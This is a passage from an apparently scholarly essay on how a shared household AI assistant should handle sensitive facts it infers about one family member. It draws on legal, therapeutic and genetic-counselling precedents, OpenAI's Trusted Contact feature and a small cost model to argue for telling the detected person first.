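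Nissenbaum accepts that it may be impossible to find an established norm for some new kinds of information, but she thinks people can still specify the five parameters and weigh the interests, values and purposes directly. They will not always agree on the result. Tamber, Puri and colleagues found in *PrivacyAlign* (2026) that any two people agreed only 78.4% of the time even on whether an AI agent's message leaked sensitive information. Households also differ in what they accept. Some of the people Li and colleagues studied were happy for a robot to recognise their faces but not to keep their voices, while others would accept only voice recognition.

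The assistant could try to solve this by asking each household about its norms, but it would probably ask whoever set it up. Nissenbaum acknowledges the objection that established norms may favour the powerful, and they can do so within a family. The father may sincerely say that his family has no secrets, though his daughter never agreed to such a rule. If the assistant relies on his answer alone, he decides for both of them whether he will learn about her pregnancy.

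## What lawyers, therapists and doctors do when they serve one family

If households disagree about what their members may know about each other, the professions that serve whole families may suggest a default. Lawyers write wills for couples, therapists treat partners together, and geneticists often look after several generations of one family. All of them sometimes learn something about one client that matters to another. The case most like an AI assistant detecting something is that of a New Jersey law firm that learned a husband's secret because a clerk had misspelled his name.

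### The husband's child and the wife's will

In October 1997 a husband and wife asked Hill Wallack, a firm of about sixty lawyers, to plan their estates. Justice Pollock's opinion in *A. v. B. v. Hill Wallack* (1999) does not name the couple, because a lower court had sealed the record. Each spouse signed a letter headed "Waiver of Conflict of Interest", which explained that information from one of them could become available to the other but did not expressly allow the firm to pass on one spouse's confidences.

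The clerk who opened the file misspelled the couple's surname. Three months later, another woman hired the same firm, Hill Wallack, to bring a paternity claim against the husband. The firm searched its records for conflicts of interest under the correct spelling and found none. When its family lawyers wrote to the husband, he hired a different firm and didn't tell them that he was already a client. A DNA test showed that he was the father. After talks about child support had failed and the mother had sued him, he and his wife signed their wills at Hill Wallack's office.

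Each spouse's will left most of their property to the other, or to the signer's own children if the other had already died. Under New Jersey law, those children included any born outside marriage. So if the wife died first, her property would go to her husband and might later pass to a child she had never heard of. His child support payments could also reduce what she inherited from him.

The firm discovered the conflict when it asked the husband's new lawyers for details of his assets and they replied that it already had them. It immediately stopped representing the mother and wrote to the husband. It believed it had to tell his wife that he had a child, though not who the child was. It suggested that he tell her himself and said it would tell her if he had not done so by a set date. He went to court to stop the firm. The trial judge refused his request, an appeal court sided with him, and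 in April 1999 the state's Supreme Court unanimously allowed the firm to tell her.

The judges had to reconcile a lawyer's duty to keep information about clients confidential with the duty to give each client what that client needs to make informed decisions. Unlike the American Bar Association's model rules, New Jersey's confidentiality rule allowed a lawyer to reveal information to repair the consequences of a client's fraud if the client had used the lawyer's services to commit it. The court read "fraud" broadly. It reasoned that spouses who plan their estates together can reasonably expect each other to mention their children, so the husband had deceived his wife and used the firm's work to do it. The judges added that he had less reason to expect secrecy because he had not confided in the firm, and that the spirit of the letters favoured sharing the information.

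The firm had also argued that another rule, on preventing serious financial injury, required it to tell the wife. The court disagreed because the child's chance of inheriting her property was too remote. It did not decide whether a lawyer who preferred to stay silent could ever be required to speak. The firm could reveal only that the child existed, because a state law protected the identities of people in paternity cases. Knowing about the child was enough for the wife to reconsider her will.

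The court treated the husband's secret as confidential even though the lawyers learned it by accident, and the judges needed the fraud exception to let them reveal it. So the father in the kitchen could not rely on this ruling just because his daughter did not confide in the assistant either. She isn't using the grocery list to deceive him. The drinking case is closer to the wills, because the assistant is helping the wife write a plan that relies on her husband being fit to drive.

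### The opposite answer in Florida

Two years earlier, the Florida Bar had approved Advisory Opinion 95-4. *Joint Representation of Spouses in Estate Planning*, an article in the Florida Bar Journal, recounts how the Bar arrived at it. The opinion considers a hypothetical couple who have used the same lawyer for years and have never discussed what would happen if one of them had a secret. Some months after they sign new wills, the husband visits the lawyer alone. He tells the lawyer that another firm has drawn up a codicil, an amendment to his will, that leaves a substantial gift to a woman with whom he is having an affair. His wife doesn't know about the codicil or the affair, and the opinion forbids the lawyer to tell her.

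The Florida committee concluded that the lawyer may not tell the wife without the husband's consent. But the lawyer also can't keep advising her while hiding something that affects her will, and so must stop representing both of them.

Members of the Bar disagreed about how the lawyer should withdraw. Under a first draft, the lawyer would have told the wife only that "professional obligations" required it. The Bar's section for property and probate lawyers objected that this might mislead her about how much was at stake. Under the final version, the lawyer tells both spouses that a conflict of interest has arisen and may advise each to find a separate lawyer. The committee accepted that this "noisy withdrawal", as lawyers call it, would almost certainly make the wife suspicious and might let her guess the secret.

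Pollock lists three differences between the cases. Florida had no exception for fraud, the Florida husband had told the lawyer his secret himself, and the Florida couple had not signed anything about sharing information. The two authorities also start from different views of how much confidentiality spouses give up when they share a lawyer. In New Jersey, the duty to inform one spouse limits the confidentiality owed to the other, while in Florida each spouse keeps a full right to confidentiality, even against the other. The Florida committee refused to assume that couples expect their lawyer to share everything, because predicting what a typical client expects is "risky business". How the lawyer learned the secret also matters less in Florida, where the Bar's Opinion 25-1 (2025) treats all information relating to a client's representation as confidential, regardless of its source, according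 to sunEthics.

Many American authorities take a middle position and let the lawyer decide. The American College of Trust and Estate Counsel, whose guidance Pollock describes, says the lawyer should first try to persuade the client to tell the other spouse. If that fails, the lawyer should consider the loyalty owed to both clients, any agreement between them, what they could reasonably expect, and the harm that telling or not telling would do. Pollock also gives two examples from a draft of the Restatement, an influential summary of American law. In both, a husband wants to set up a trust for a child he has hidden from his wife. If the money comes out of a gift he had planned for charity, his wife loses nothing and the lawyer may keep the secret. If the trust would take a large part of her expected inheritance, the lawyer must withdraw unless the husband agrees to disclosure, and may choose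 to tell her. The secret affects the work she hired the lawyer to do only in the second case, though she might be equally upset to learn of the child in either.

### Secrets in couple therapy

Therapists who treat couples can expect to hear secrets, because one partner may phone between sessions or come to an appointment alone. The American Association for Marriage and Family Therapy's code of ethics forbids therapists to reveal one person's confidences to others in the treatment without that person's prior written permission. A therapist who wants to be free to share such secrets therefore has to get permission before hearing them.

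Many couples therapists have a "no secrets" policy. *9.2 Ethical Considerations*, a section of a counselling textbook, explains that the therapist tells the couple at the outset that significant information from a private conversation may have to be shared if it is relevant to their goals. This makes it harder for one partner to turn the therapist into an ally against the other. The therapist also doesn't have to remember who knows what in each couple.

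The main objection to a no-secrets policy is that clients tell the therapist less. In *How keeping secrets can help couples therapy succeed*, Caldwell (2024), a Californian therapist who has served on the association's ethics committee, describes changing his mind about the policy. He used one early in his career, and his clients signed it but kept their secrets from him as well as from each other. Very few reported violence, although research finds that it is common among couples, and affairs surprised him as well as the betrayed partner.

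His clients now agree that he has the right, but not the obligation, to share what they tell him alone. He reports that they immediately became more honest. He began to hear early about affairs, violent arguments and substance abuse, often from people who badly wanted their partner to know but feared that telling them would end the relationship. He could then help them decide how and when to say it. The drawbacks are that he sometimes has to pretend not to know something and, on rare occasions, has revealed a secret before the client was ready.

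This is one therapist's experience, without a comparison group, but it supports the worry that people would confide less in an assistant that reports on them.

Other therapists share what one partner confides only if that partner signs a separate release. This protects each partner's privacy best, but the therapist may then spend months trying to repair a marriage that one partner has already decided to leave.

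### Personal and joint accounts of genetic information

In genetics, a fact about one person can also be evidence about another. *Genetic information* (Parker and Lucassen, 2004) begins with Helen Cross, whose four-year-old son has Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that a healthy woman can pass on to her sons. A test shows that Helen carries the mutation, and her sister, Penelope Yates, who is ten weeks pregnant, may carry it too. The case raises the question of whether the result belongs to Helen alone or to the family.

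If the result belongs to Helen alone, doctors can use it to help Penelope only with Helen's consent, or if silence would put Penelope at risk of death or serious harm. Parker and Lucassen call this the personal account. They prefer to treat the result like a joint bank account, which every holder may inspect unless there is a good reason to prevent it. They argue that patients benefit from information about their relatives' illnesses, which doctors collect for the family history, often without asking those relatives, so it would be unfair for a patient to deny those relatives the same benefit. *Exploring the potential duty of care in clinical genomics under UK law* explains that the joint account reverses the default, so that doctors routinely share a result and need a reason to withhold it.

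Helen's result is shared information because Penelope can learn something about her own body from it. The father might say that his family's grocery records are literally a joint account, but he would learn nothing about his own body from his daughter's pregnancy, even though it would affect him greatly. The son in the memory case has a slightly better claim because some forms of dementia run in families, but a few repeated questions about an eye appointment are not evidence of an inherited disease.

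Parker and Lucassen later made a narrower proposal in *Using a genetic test result in the care of family members* (2018). They discuss a 34-year-old woman who fears that she will develop breast cancer. Her doctor knows from her aunt's test which mutation runs in the family, but the aunt does not want relatives to have her medical information. Parker and Lucassen would let the doctor use this knowledge to choose the right test, but tell the niece only that her family has a known mutation. The aunt's cancer would stay confidential. They would do this only for relatives who come to a doctor with a concern, so doctors would not have to trace everyone who might be at risk.

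They concede that in a small family in conflict, the niece might guess whose result it was. *Cascade counselling and testing. Recommendations of the European Society of Human Genetics* describes such anonymity as often illusory, because modern families are small. It also criticises testing only patients who have agreed in advance to inform their relatives, which it calls a "coercive offer". Patients could still withdraw their consent after the test, leaving the doctor with the original problem.

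Angus Clarke, a geneticist who has debated Lucassen in public, thinks that people should normally decide for themselves whether to share their genetic status. Lucassen and Clarke look for common ground in their 2021 paper, *In the family*. They agree that a laboratory may use one relative's result to test another, and that the first relative can't veto this. They also agree that doctors should first encourage the patient to tell the family. If the patient refused and the disease were a preventable cancer, Clarke would eventually tell the relatives himself. He would be much more reluctant if medicine had nothing to offer them.

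Reportedly, few patients refuse outright to tell their relatives. According to *Approaching confidentiality at a familial level in genomic medicine*, they more often put it off, or say they will and then don't.

### The daughter who was not told

One refusal led to a court case in England, *ABC v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust*. In 2007 a man killed his wife. A court convicted him of manslaughter by reason of diminished responsibility and sent him to a psychiatric hospital, where one of his daughters, known as ABC, joined him in family therapy. By July 2009 his doctors thought he probably had Huntington's disease, an incurable brain disease that a parent has a 50% chance of passing on to each child. ABC became pregnant the same month.

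The doctors asked him whether they could tell his daughters. He refused because he feared that ABC would end her pregnancy. A test confirmed his disease in November, and ABC gave birth the following April. She learned of his diagnosis that August from a doctor who, according to NHS Resolution's *Case of note*, revealed it inadvertently. In 2013 she tested positive too. She sued three NHS bodies, arguing that she would have had an abortion if they had warned her in time.

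Mrs Justice Yip decided the case in February 2020. ABC was a patient of the mental health trust that ran the family therapy, but Yip held that this did not in itself entitle her to another patient's confidential information. However, Yip recognised a new legal duty for the trust to balance ABC's interest in knowing her risk against her father's interest in confidentiality and the public's interest in medical confidentiality generally.

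The trust owed ABC this duty because of its close relationship with her. According to Quarterly Medical Law Review's *ABC v St George’s Healthcare NHS Trust & Ors* (2020), the trust's clinicians had worked with her, knew how little support she had, had foreseen that not telling her might harm her, and could have told her in a supportive setting. The geneticists knew about her situation but had no such relationship with her, so they owed her no duty. The defendants had warned that such a duty would take up the health service's time. One doctor remarked that the trust had arguably spent far more time not telling her than telling her would have taken.

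ABC still lost her case. Her father's psychiatrist had consulted a geneticist and other colleagues before deciding not to tell her. The expert witnesses disagreed about whether he was right, and Yip held that a responsible body of medical opinion supported him. She was also not convinced that ABC would have had a test and an abortion in the short time available. When ABC learned of the diagnosis, her sister was in early pregnancy, and ABC did not want her told. At a hospital ethics committee meeting, a majority voted not to tell the sister, who later tested negative.

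McMillan (2020), in *ABC v St George's Healthcare Trust and Ors*, describes the result as a "duty to consider" rather than a duty to warn. Lucassen doubts that the psychiatric team really considered telling ABC. She thinks the evidence suggested that they wanted to but believed the law forbade it without her father's consent. She and Clarke agree that, because ABC could see her father's symptoms, the team could have told her that something inherited might explain them and offered to refer her to a genetics service. She would have learned of her own risk without hearing his diagnosis.

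### What carries over to a household

All three professions normally begin with the person whose secret it is. Hill Wallack wrote to the husband before it approached his wife, Caldwell helps clients tell their partners, and the doctors asked ABC's father for permission. This supports the order in an inform-first rule. But lawyers and therapists are usually talking to someone who already knows the secret, so they only have to ask what that person wants to do about it. The 16-year-old may not know she is pregnant, and the mother may not have noticed how often she repeats herself, so they might first find out from the assistant.

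The lawyers' test of relevance works well here. A lawyer who serves a couple tells one spouse about the other only what affects the work they are doing together. The father asked about grocery spending, and he can understand the total without knowing whether his daughter is pregnant. The son needs only the date of the eye appointment. But the husband's drinking, if the assistant is right about it, affects his wife's plan for Thursday. That makes her claim the strongest of the three, even without the special rules that let professionals warn of danger. The test would be useless if someone had asked the assistant to look after the family in general, because almost everything would be relevant.

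It is much harder for an assistant than for a lawyer or doctor to reveal only part of a finding. Hill Wallack could mention a child without naming it, and a doctor can mention a family mutation without naming the aunt. If the assistant told the father that somebody in the house might be pregnant, he could probably work out who it was. Even suggesting that the wife drive on Thursday would lead her to ask why.

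Withdrawal is also a poor option. The lawyer in the Florida case can send the couple to two other lawyers, but a shared assistant may run the calendars, shopping and lights for everyone. If it stopped serving the household, it would harm people who had nothing to do with the secret. If it refused only to discuss the groceries, the refusal would act as a small noisy withdrawal and make the father suspicious. The Florida committee could tolerate the wife's suspicions because she would soon have her own lawyer to investigate them, whereas the father would probably begin by questioning his daughter.

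The discretion that Caldwell and many estate lawyers prefer depends partly on their accountability. A lawyer who handles a secret badly risks a malpractice claim or disciplinary proceedings. In ABC's case, a judge could question the clinicians, read their records and compare their decision with what other responsible doctors would have done. An assistant has no licence to lose, and it often has to answer in seconds, without a colleague to consult. The Florida committee rejected discretion because lawyers needed an unambiguous rule, and this reason is stronger for a system that makes the same kind of decision in millions of homes. But the committee could adopt a rigid rule partly because its lawyer was allowed to withdraw. An assistant that can't withdraw will need some room for exceptions, and the company that makes it would have to answer for how the assistant uses them.

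The professions' rules are also written for clients who largely control what the professional learns. Caldwell's clients could get around his no-secrets policy by saying nothing, and Hill Wallack learned of the child only by coincidence. An assistant can learn such things in an ordinary week from people who haven't decided to tell it anything. A no-secrets policy would therefore expose far more at home than in a therapist's office. Household members also haven't signed anything like the couple's letters. An agreement in which each member accepts rules about findings in advance could fill that gap, but a teenager who had to accept them to use the family's speaker would also be facing a coercive offer.

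## Telling the detected person first

Most families will never sign an agreement about findings, so an assistant needs a default rule. The leading candidate is the inform-first rule. If a finding is important enough to mention, the assistant tells the detected person first and tells nobody else without a special reason, such as serious danger to another person. Paying for the assistant is not a special reason, nor is asking it a question to which the finding is relevant.

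An assistant that told the daughter about her possible pregnancy on Monday and her father on Tuesday would follow the order in this rule, but it would still have told him without a reason. The rule also covers only what is "important enough to mention", since most people wouldn't want a kitchen speaker to comment on every late night or extra biscuit. A reasonable test is whether the person would probably want to know and could do something about it.

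### Why the order matters

The pregnancy would change the daughter's life more than anyone else's. It affects her father too, because he may end up supporting a grandchild, but he can hear about it later, preferably from her. British doctors give their patients a similar priority. Under the General Medical Council's *Disclosures for the protection of patients and others*, a doctor who wants to disclose something for an adult patient's own protection should usually ask the patient first and accept a refusal, even if it leaves the patient, but nobody else, at risk of death. This guidance is for adults who can make their own decisions, so it fits the husband better than the daughter or the mother.

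The detected person can also usually correct a mistake faster than anyone else, which is important when most alarms may be false.

Telling the daughter first leaves more choices open. She can tell her father tonight, talk to an aunt, or wait until she has taken a test, and the assistant can still alert someone if she turns out to be in danger. Telling her father can't be undone. But waiting also removes choices, because the pregnancy advances every week, so this is a reason to tell her first only while delay does little harm compared with exposure.

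People who expect an assistant to report them will also hide things from it. Teenagers already do this with doctors. According to *Confidentiality Issues and Use of Sexually Transmitted Disease Services*, 22.6% of sexually experienced American 15- to 17-year-olds surveyed from 2013 to 2015 said they would not seek sexual or reproductive health care because their parents might find out, compared with 5.4% of 23- to 25-year-olds on a parent's insurance. Teenagers in *Understanding adolescents’ perspectives on suicide risk screening in primary care* said they would be more honest about suicidal thoughts if their parents left the room. Some kept quiet because they did not know what a doctor has to tell parents. Even a brief conversation about confidentiality seems to make young patients more willing to talk, according to the review *A Matter of Trust*, so household members should know the assistant's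 rule before the assistant has to apply it.

Adults can be just as wary. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. About a fifth said they had turned to AI partly because they feared what would happen if they told a professional. The researchers also asked everyone to rank six ways a chatbot could respond to a user who says they are thinking about suicide, then calculated how strongly each person preferred crisis resources or a handoff to a human over further conversation. This preference was weakest among the people a chatbot would most often have reason to report. The average score was 1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, 0.54 among those who had had some, and 0.07 among those with two or more signs of high risk.

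These studies are about what people choose to tell doctors and chatbots, whereas the assistant worked out the pregnancy from records. But the daughter can withhold records too, by unlinking her ring and buying her ginger tea with cash. The assistant would then be less useful to her and less likely to detect an emergency. Nobody has measured how many household members would react this way.

### How much delay the rule can bear

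We can use a small model to work out when telling the daughter first is worth the delay. Suppose she is pregnant, and the assistant can either tell her father at once or tell her first. If it tells him at once, the harm from his finding out is h.

If the assistant tells her first, there is a probability p that she acts herself, for example by taking a test and seeing a doctor, and the model counts no cost. With probability 1 − p she does nothing, and the assistant then tells her father after all. In that event she suffers the exposure and also the harm of the lost time, c. The expected cost of telling her first is therefore:

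(1 − p)(h + c)

This is less than h when:

c/h < p/(1 − p)

If p is 0.6, the right-hand side is 1.5, so telling her first is better as long as the delay does less than one and a half times as much harm as the exposure. The limit changes quickly with p:

| Chance that the person acts (p) | Delay may cost up to |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 times the exposure |
| 0.4 | 0.67 times |
| 0.6 | 1.5 times |
| 0.8 | 4 times |
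| 0.9 | 9 times |

Nobody knows p for a household assistant. The nearest figures are discouraging and come from medicine, where doctors often leave it to patients to warn relatives or sexual partners. *Health System Factors Influencing Partner Notification for STIs and HIV* reports that when Malawian clinics left HIV patients to tell their partners, only 24% of the partners came for a test. *Privacy Implications of Contacting the At-Risk Relatives of Patients* reports an Australian study which found that relatives had not heard about a genetic risk in more than half of families. If p is 0.24, it is better to tell the father at once when the harm from delay is more than about a third of the harm from exposure.

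However, those patients had to give somebody else bad news, which people put off. The daughter only has to find out about her own body, so she is probably more likely to act. The husband may be less likely to act, since he already knows how much he drinks and has not stopped.

The model's assumption is that exposure does more harm than good. If the father would react kindly and get his daughter to a doctor the same day, h could be negative, in which case telling him at once would always be better. The assistant can't know in advance how he would react, but a girl with a kind father is also more likely to go to him herself, so waiting does less harm in the families where telling him would help. Telling him would do the most harm in families where she has good reason to fear him.

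The model also assumes that the assistant tells her father if she does nothing, which the inform-first rule normally forbids. If the assistant never tells him, the expected harm of telling her first is (1 − p)d, where d is the harm of leaving the pregnancy unattended. Telling her first is then better when d/h is less than 1/(1 − p), which is 2.5 when p is 0.6. A lasting harm such as d may well be larger than c, so this condition is harder to meet than it looks.

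The assistant may also be wrong about the pregnancy, which makes the case for telling her first much stronger. Suppose that only three in twenty suspicions are correct, as in the example of the twenty households, and that a false one does as much harm as a true one if it reaches a father. With p still at 0.6, telling her first would be better even if delay did fifteen times as much harm as exposure. This holds only if the assistant believes a daughter who says she isn't pregnant.

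Lastly, the model includes no harm from the telling itself. This is wrong if the news distresses the detected person or she would rather not have known, and it can be badly wrong if she is dangerous.

### Giving her the news

The assistant needs a channel that only the daughter can open, such as her own profile on her own phone. The notification should not show the subject on a locked screen. Her father administers the account, so the message must also stay out of any history he can read. American hospitals have faced this problem with online health records that parents can open. According to *The 21st Century Cures Act and Multiuser Electronic Health Record Access*, some children's hospitals responded by blocking all clinical notes from several clinics, including those for adolescents, psychiatry and substance abuse.

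Some homes have no private channel for telling the detected person. If a daughter has only the kitchen speaker, or her father can read everything on her phone, telling her may also reveal it to him. The assistant should then usually say nothing until she asks it something herself and nobody else can hear. A company that doesn't give every member a private channel should not let its assistant volunteer findings about members' health.

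The father needs an answer about the groceries in seconds, but the assistant can wait a few hours to message his daughter. It should choose a time when she is likely to be awake and alone, preferably when a clinic is open. It should not wait weeks to collect more evidence, because the early weeks may matter most to her.

The message should report what the assistant observed and leave the diagnosis to her or a doctor. It might read: "You haven't added pads to the shopping list for two months, and your ring shows you've been sleeping badly. There could be many reasons, and I may be wrong. I haven't told anyone else. Would you like help with this?" She will probably understand the implication, but she can reply that she now buys her pads at school. The sentence about not telling anyone must be true, and if she asks, the assistant should explain when it would tell someone.

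Varadarajan and colleagues' survey of AI users supports this plain style. Participants rated honesty about uncertainty and limits as the most important of seven qualities in a chatbot's emotional support, followed by openness about the limits of privacy. Emotional warmth came last, though most of the ratings were close together.

Even so, getting such news from a machine may be upsetting. The closest evidence comes from relatives of cancer patients who received a letter from a genetics clinic about their own risk. In interviews for *The experience of receiving a letter from a cancer genetics clinic*, many described worry, fear or confusion but still found the letter acceptable. Those who knew it was coming said this helped them cope. In similar studies, 76% of Danish and 91% of Finnish participants found it generally acceptable to learn of such a risk by letter. However, a clinic has experts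 whom a frightened relative can phone, and its letter rests on better evidence than a grocery list. Still, some people may find a machine easier to face. Over half of the participants in the AI survey had chosen AI over a person partly because they worried about being judged or misunderstood.

The assistant should offer to help the detected person reach someone else. It could help the daughter find a pharmacy, clinic or helpline, or work out how to tell somebody she trusts. Survey participants whose chatbot had suggested a friend, relative or peer were more likely to report contacting someone they trusted, while suggestions to seek professional help showed no such link. The survey can't establish that the suggestion caused the contact. Varadarajan and colleagues also warn that a chatbot should not assume a relationship is safe, so the daughter should choose whom to contact.

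Apple came to a similar view about its warnings to children who receive nude images. In 2021 it planned to let the system notify the parents of children under 13 who viewed such an image. It dropped the plan after hearing that this could put some children at risk, 9to5Mac reported, and gave children of any age the option of messaging someone they trust. In the current version, children under 13 need a parent to enter a passcode before they can see the image, according to Apple.

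After that, the assistant should leave her alone. Somebody else could see each further message, and daily reminders would feel like surveillance. The assistant can keep its offer open, since people who refuse help at first may change their minds, as the General Medical Council notes about adult patients. A second message makes sense if the evidence changes substantially or if she is about to lose an important choice.

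### If nothing seems to happen

If she doesn't answer, the assistant learns very little. She may have bought a test with cash or seen the school nurse, and neither would appear in the household's records. If the assistant told a father whenever his daughter didn't answer, it would also report girls who weren't pregnant and ignored the message because they thought it was silly. An answer may also be unreliable. *Public support for healthcare-mediated disclosure of hereditary cancer risk information* describes a study of genetic risk in which 80% of patients said they had told at least one close relative, but 22% of the relatives whom researchers then contacted said they had heard nothing.

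The fall detector in an Apple Watch sensibly treats silence as a reason to call for help only when there is also a sign that the wearer can't respond. When the watch detects a hard fall, it taps the wearer's wrist, sounds an alarm and offers to call for help, according to Apple. If the wearer is moving, it waits for an answer and makes no automatic call. If the wearer has been immobile for about a minute, it calls the emergency services and then messages the wearer's emergency contacts. A household assistant rarely has a sign as clear as immobility, and nothing in the daughter's grocery list could provide one.

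If the detected person doesn't respond, the assistant should therefore normally drop the matter. If there is a special reason to tell someone else, the assistant should usually warn the detected person first and give them a deadline, as the New Jersey law firm did with the husband who had hidden a child. HIV clinics have tested such deadlines through contract referral, in which a patient agrees to send partners for a test within a fixed time. If the patient doesn't, a health worker contacts the partners without naming the patient. Patients in one Malawian study had seven days, according to *HIV status disclosure during acute HIV infection in Malawi*.

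Dalal, Johnson and colleagues (2017) reviewed contract referral and other methods for the World Health Organization in *Improving HIV test uptake and case finding with assisted partner notification services*. They found one randomised trial comparing contract referral with leaving patients to tell their partners alone, in which contract referral led to about twice as many partners being tested. They rated this evidence as very low in quality because it came from a single trial with imprecise results, and staff and patients knew which method each patient was getting. Reports of harm after any kind of partner notification were rare, at 0% to 3% in the studies that recorded it. *Understanding attitudes, barriers and challenges in a small island nation* reported that people in Barbados who were asked about the options found contract referral the most acceptable. It left patients some control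 but allowed the health worker to tell partners if the patients did not.

This is the best available evidence for telling the person first and someone else later, but it supports a deadline only where another person is at risk. A sexual partner may have HIV without knowing it, and treatment could save their life. The father's health doesn't depend on learning about his daughter's pregnancy.

### The right not to know

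Some people would rather not learn what the assistant has found. A European convention on biomedicine, quoted in *The best interests of the child and the return of results*, entitles people to know any information collected about their health but protects their wish not to know it. The law may limit this protection in exceptional cases, such as when the information would let a patient prevent a disease or when another person is at risk.

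In *The right not to know*, Davies and Savulescu (2021) discuss Peter, an imaginary participant in a medical study who doesn't want to know whether he has mutations that may cause Alzheimer's disease. Critics of a right not to know argue that people who refuse important information can't properly govern their own lives. Its defenders reply that Peter can govern his life by deciding what he wants to know. Davies and Savulescu seek a compromise by separating the decision whether to receive information from later decisions that depend on it. A woman whose parent has Huntington's disease can understand her own risk and still decline the test, though she will then plan her life with less knowledge.

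But she has to know roughly what she is refusing. Davies and Savulescu use John Stuart Mill's example of a traveller about to step onto an unsafe bridge. You may stop him to warn him, because he presumably doesn't want to fall into the river. If he already knows the danger and wants to cross anyway, Mill thinks you must let him.

This makes it hard for an assistant to ask before it tells. If it asks the mother whether she would like to hear something about her memory, she learns most of the news from the question. As Davies and Savulescu put it, "the asking does the telling". If it asks only whether she wants to hear "something about your health", it reveals less, but she can't make an informed choice because the news might be about anything from her eyes to her heart.

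The assistant can avoid this by asking everyone before there is anything to tell. Hospitals offer all pregnant women a standard set of screening tests, so the offer tells no woman anything about her own pregnancy. Similarly, according to Vence's *The Right to Know—or Not*, an American presidential commission on bioethics recommended in December 2013 that companies, doctors and researchers anticipate unexpected findings and settle with each person beforehand whether they wish to hear them. At set-up, an assistant could privately ask each household member which subjects they want to hear about, such as memory, drinking or pregnancy.

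Davies and Savulescu point out that such choices can still leak information. A patient who has asked to be told any diagnosis except one can guess that they have it if the doctor then gives none. This is less of a problem for the mother, because she isn't waiting for a result, and an assistant that rarely volunteers anything says nothing about her health on most days.

If nobody has asked beforehand, the answer depends on the finding. The daughter will eventually learn that she is pregnant whatever the assistant does, but learning early gives her more choices. Like Mill's traveller, she would probably want the warning. The mother's wishes are harder to guess, since a failing memory may have no cure, though she might still want time to arrange her affairs. The evidence is also weaker in her case. Hofmann (2016), in *Incidental findings of uncertain significance*, questions whether unexpected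 genetic findings are usually as accurate and useful as those who recommend reporting them assume. An assistant has even less reason to be confident about a few repeated questions. If the mother has expressed no preference, the assistant can mention only the questions and offer to display the date.

The detected person's son may be freer to tell her than the assistant is. Davies and Savulescu treat the right not to know as a claim against professionals such as doctors, so a father with Huntington's disease doesn't violate it by telling his daughter he has it. An assistant that is run by a company and holds years of records seems more like a clinic than a relative, so it should respect a refusal to be told, as a clinic would.

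### OpenAI's Trusted Contact

The nearest working example of this procedure is a feature of ChatGPT, which OpenAI began to introduce on 7 May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it can alert a friend or relative if a user seems to be in serious danger of self-harm:

1. An adult user names one other adult in the settings. That person receives an invitation that explains the role and has a week to accept it. The feature is inactive until they do.
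2. Automated systems monitor the user's chats. If they detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact and suggests ways to begin the conversation.
3. A small team of trained people reviews the case. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers also think the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message. It gives the general reason and asks them to check in, but includes no quotations or other details from the chats.

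According to OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the user always receives a warning before a reviewer sees the conversation or the contact is notified. The page's sample message to the contact names the user and says that the user discussed suicide, but adds that the system may have misunderstood. It also says that the contact is not responsible for keeping the user safe.

A household assistant could borrow several parts of this design, especially the user's choice of contact. The daughter might choose an aunt who lives elsewhere, whereas a rule based on account ownership would always send the message to her father. The short notice also shows how an assistant can reveal a concern without sharing the records behind it, although for a pregnancy, even the general reason would reveal the secret.

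The differences are large, however. Users must opt in and be at least 18, or 19 in South Korea. For teenagers, OpenAI offers alerts to a parent or guardian whose account is linked to theirs. The feature covers only self-harm, and only in what users write to ChatGPT, while the daughter wrote nothing about a pregnancy. OpenAI also describes no waiting period in which a user could cancel the notice by phoning the contact, so the warning may give the user less than an hour to speak first. That may be right when someone's life is at risk, but it would be far too short for a girl who has just learned that she may be pregnant.

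Human review would also be harder to justify at home. It can catch a false alarm before it reaches a relative, and it makes someone accountable for the decision. But in the pregnancy case, a stranger would be reading a 16-year-old's shopping and sleep records to judge whether she was pregnant, which might intrude on her more than the message under review. Under the inform-first rule, review is usually unnecessary because only the detected person receives the message. It can be reserved for the rare cases in which the assistant may have to tell someone else.

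Nobody outside OpenAI knows how well Trusted Contact works. The company spoke of "good adoption" but gave no figures, according to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). The reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen a notice about the feature, and neither did a colleague who opened a new account. When the reporter asked ChatGPT's voice version about it, it first suggested that she was thinking of another app. In September the feature still didn't work in voice conversations, the main way people use a kitchen speaker.

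The psychologist Ursula Whiteside told NPR that people in her organisation's support groups wanted to be able to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, doubted that a chatbot could persuade people to involve anyone else if they see themselves as a burden. Her doubt fits the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, in which the most common reason people gave for turning to AI rather than a person was that they didn't want to burden or worry others. An opt-in system may miss many of the people who need it most. The inform-first rule can apply without enrolment because, in ordinary cases, it involves nobody but the detected person.

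### When a warning is dangerous

Telling the detected person first can be a serious mistake if that person is the danger. Suppose the assistant is organizing the household's devices and notices that a location tracker paired with the husband's phone travels everywhere with his wife's car. If the assistant told him first, he could hide the tracker better, destroy the evidence or hurt her. In the model, p would be close to zero, and c would include whatever he did with the warning.

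Under the General Medical Council's guidance, doctors need not ask for a patient's consent to disclose information if asking would put someone at risk of serious harm or defeat the purpose of the disclosure, or if there is no time. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that AI companies that report a user to the police tell the user only once the risk has passed, because an earlier warning could defeat the purpose of the report. But it would allow a report only if it concerned serious harm to life or physical safety, a human had reviewed it and the company passed on no more than necessary. It also recommends that risks of self-harm go to crisis or emergency services instead of the police, partly because people who fear forced intervention may conceal suicidal thoughts.

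The main difficulty in the drinking case is deciding how much danger justifies telling someone else before the husband. The chance that he will hide his whisky is not enough on its own. Almost anyone can hide something once they know others can notice it, so an assistant that told someone else first whenever the detected person might hide something would hardly ever tell that person first.

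## What owning the account entitles a person to know

Some account holders will object to an inform-first rule because it gives them no findings about anyone else. The father in the pregnancy case chose the assistant, pays for it and keeps it running. He might say that his own device should not withhold information from him in his own kitchen.

Someone might be called the owner for paying for the assistant, registering the account, administering the settings or being the person it serves. He treats these as a single thing, and in his house the father does all four. In the drinking case, the husband registered the account, his wife administers it, they both pay, and the assistant is serving her while she plans the week.

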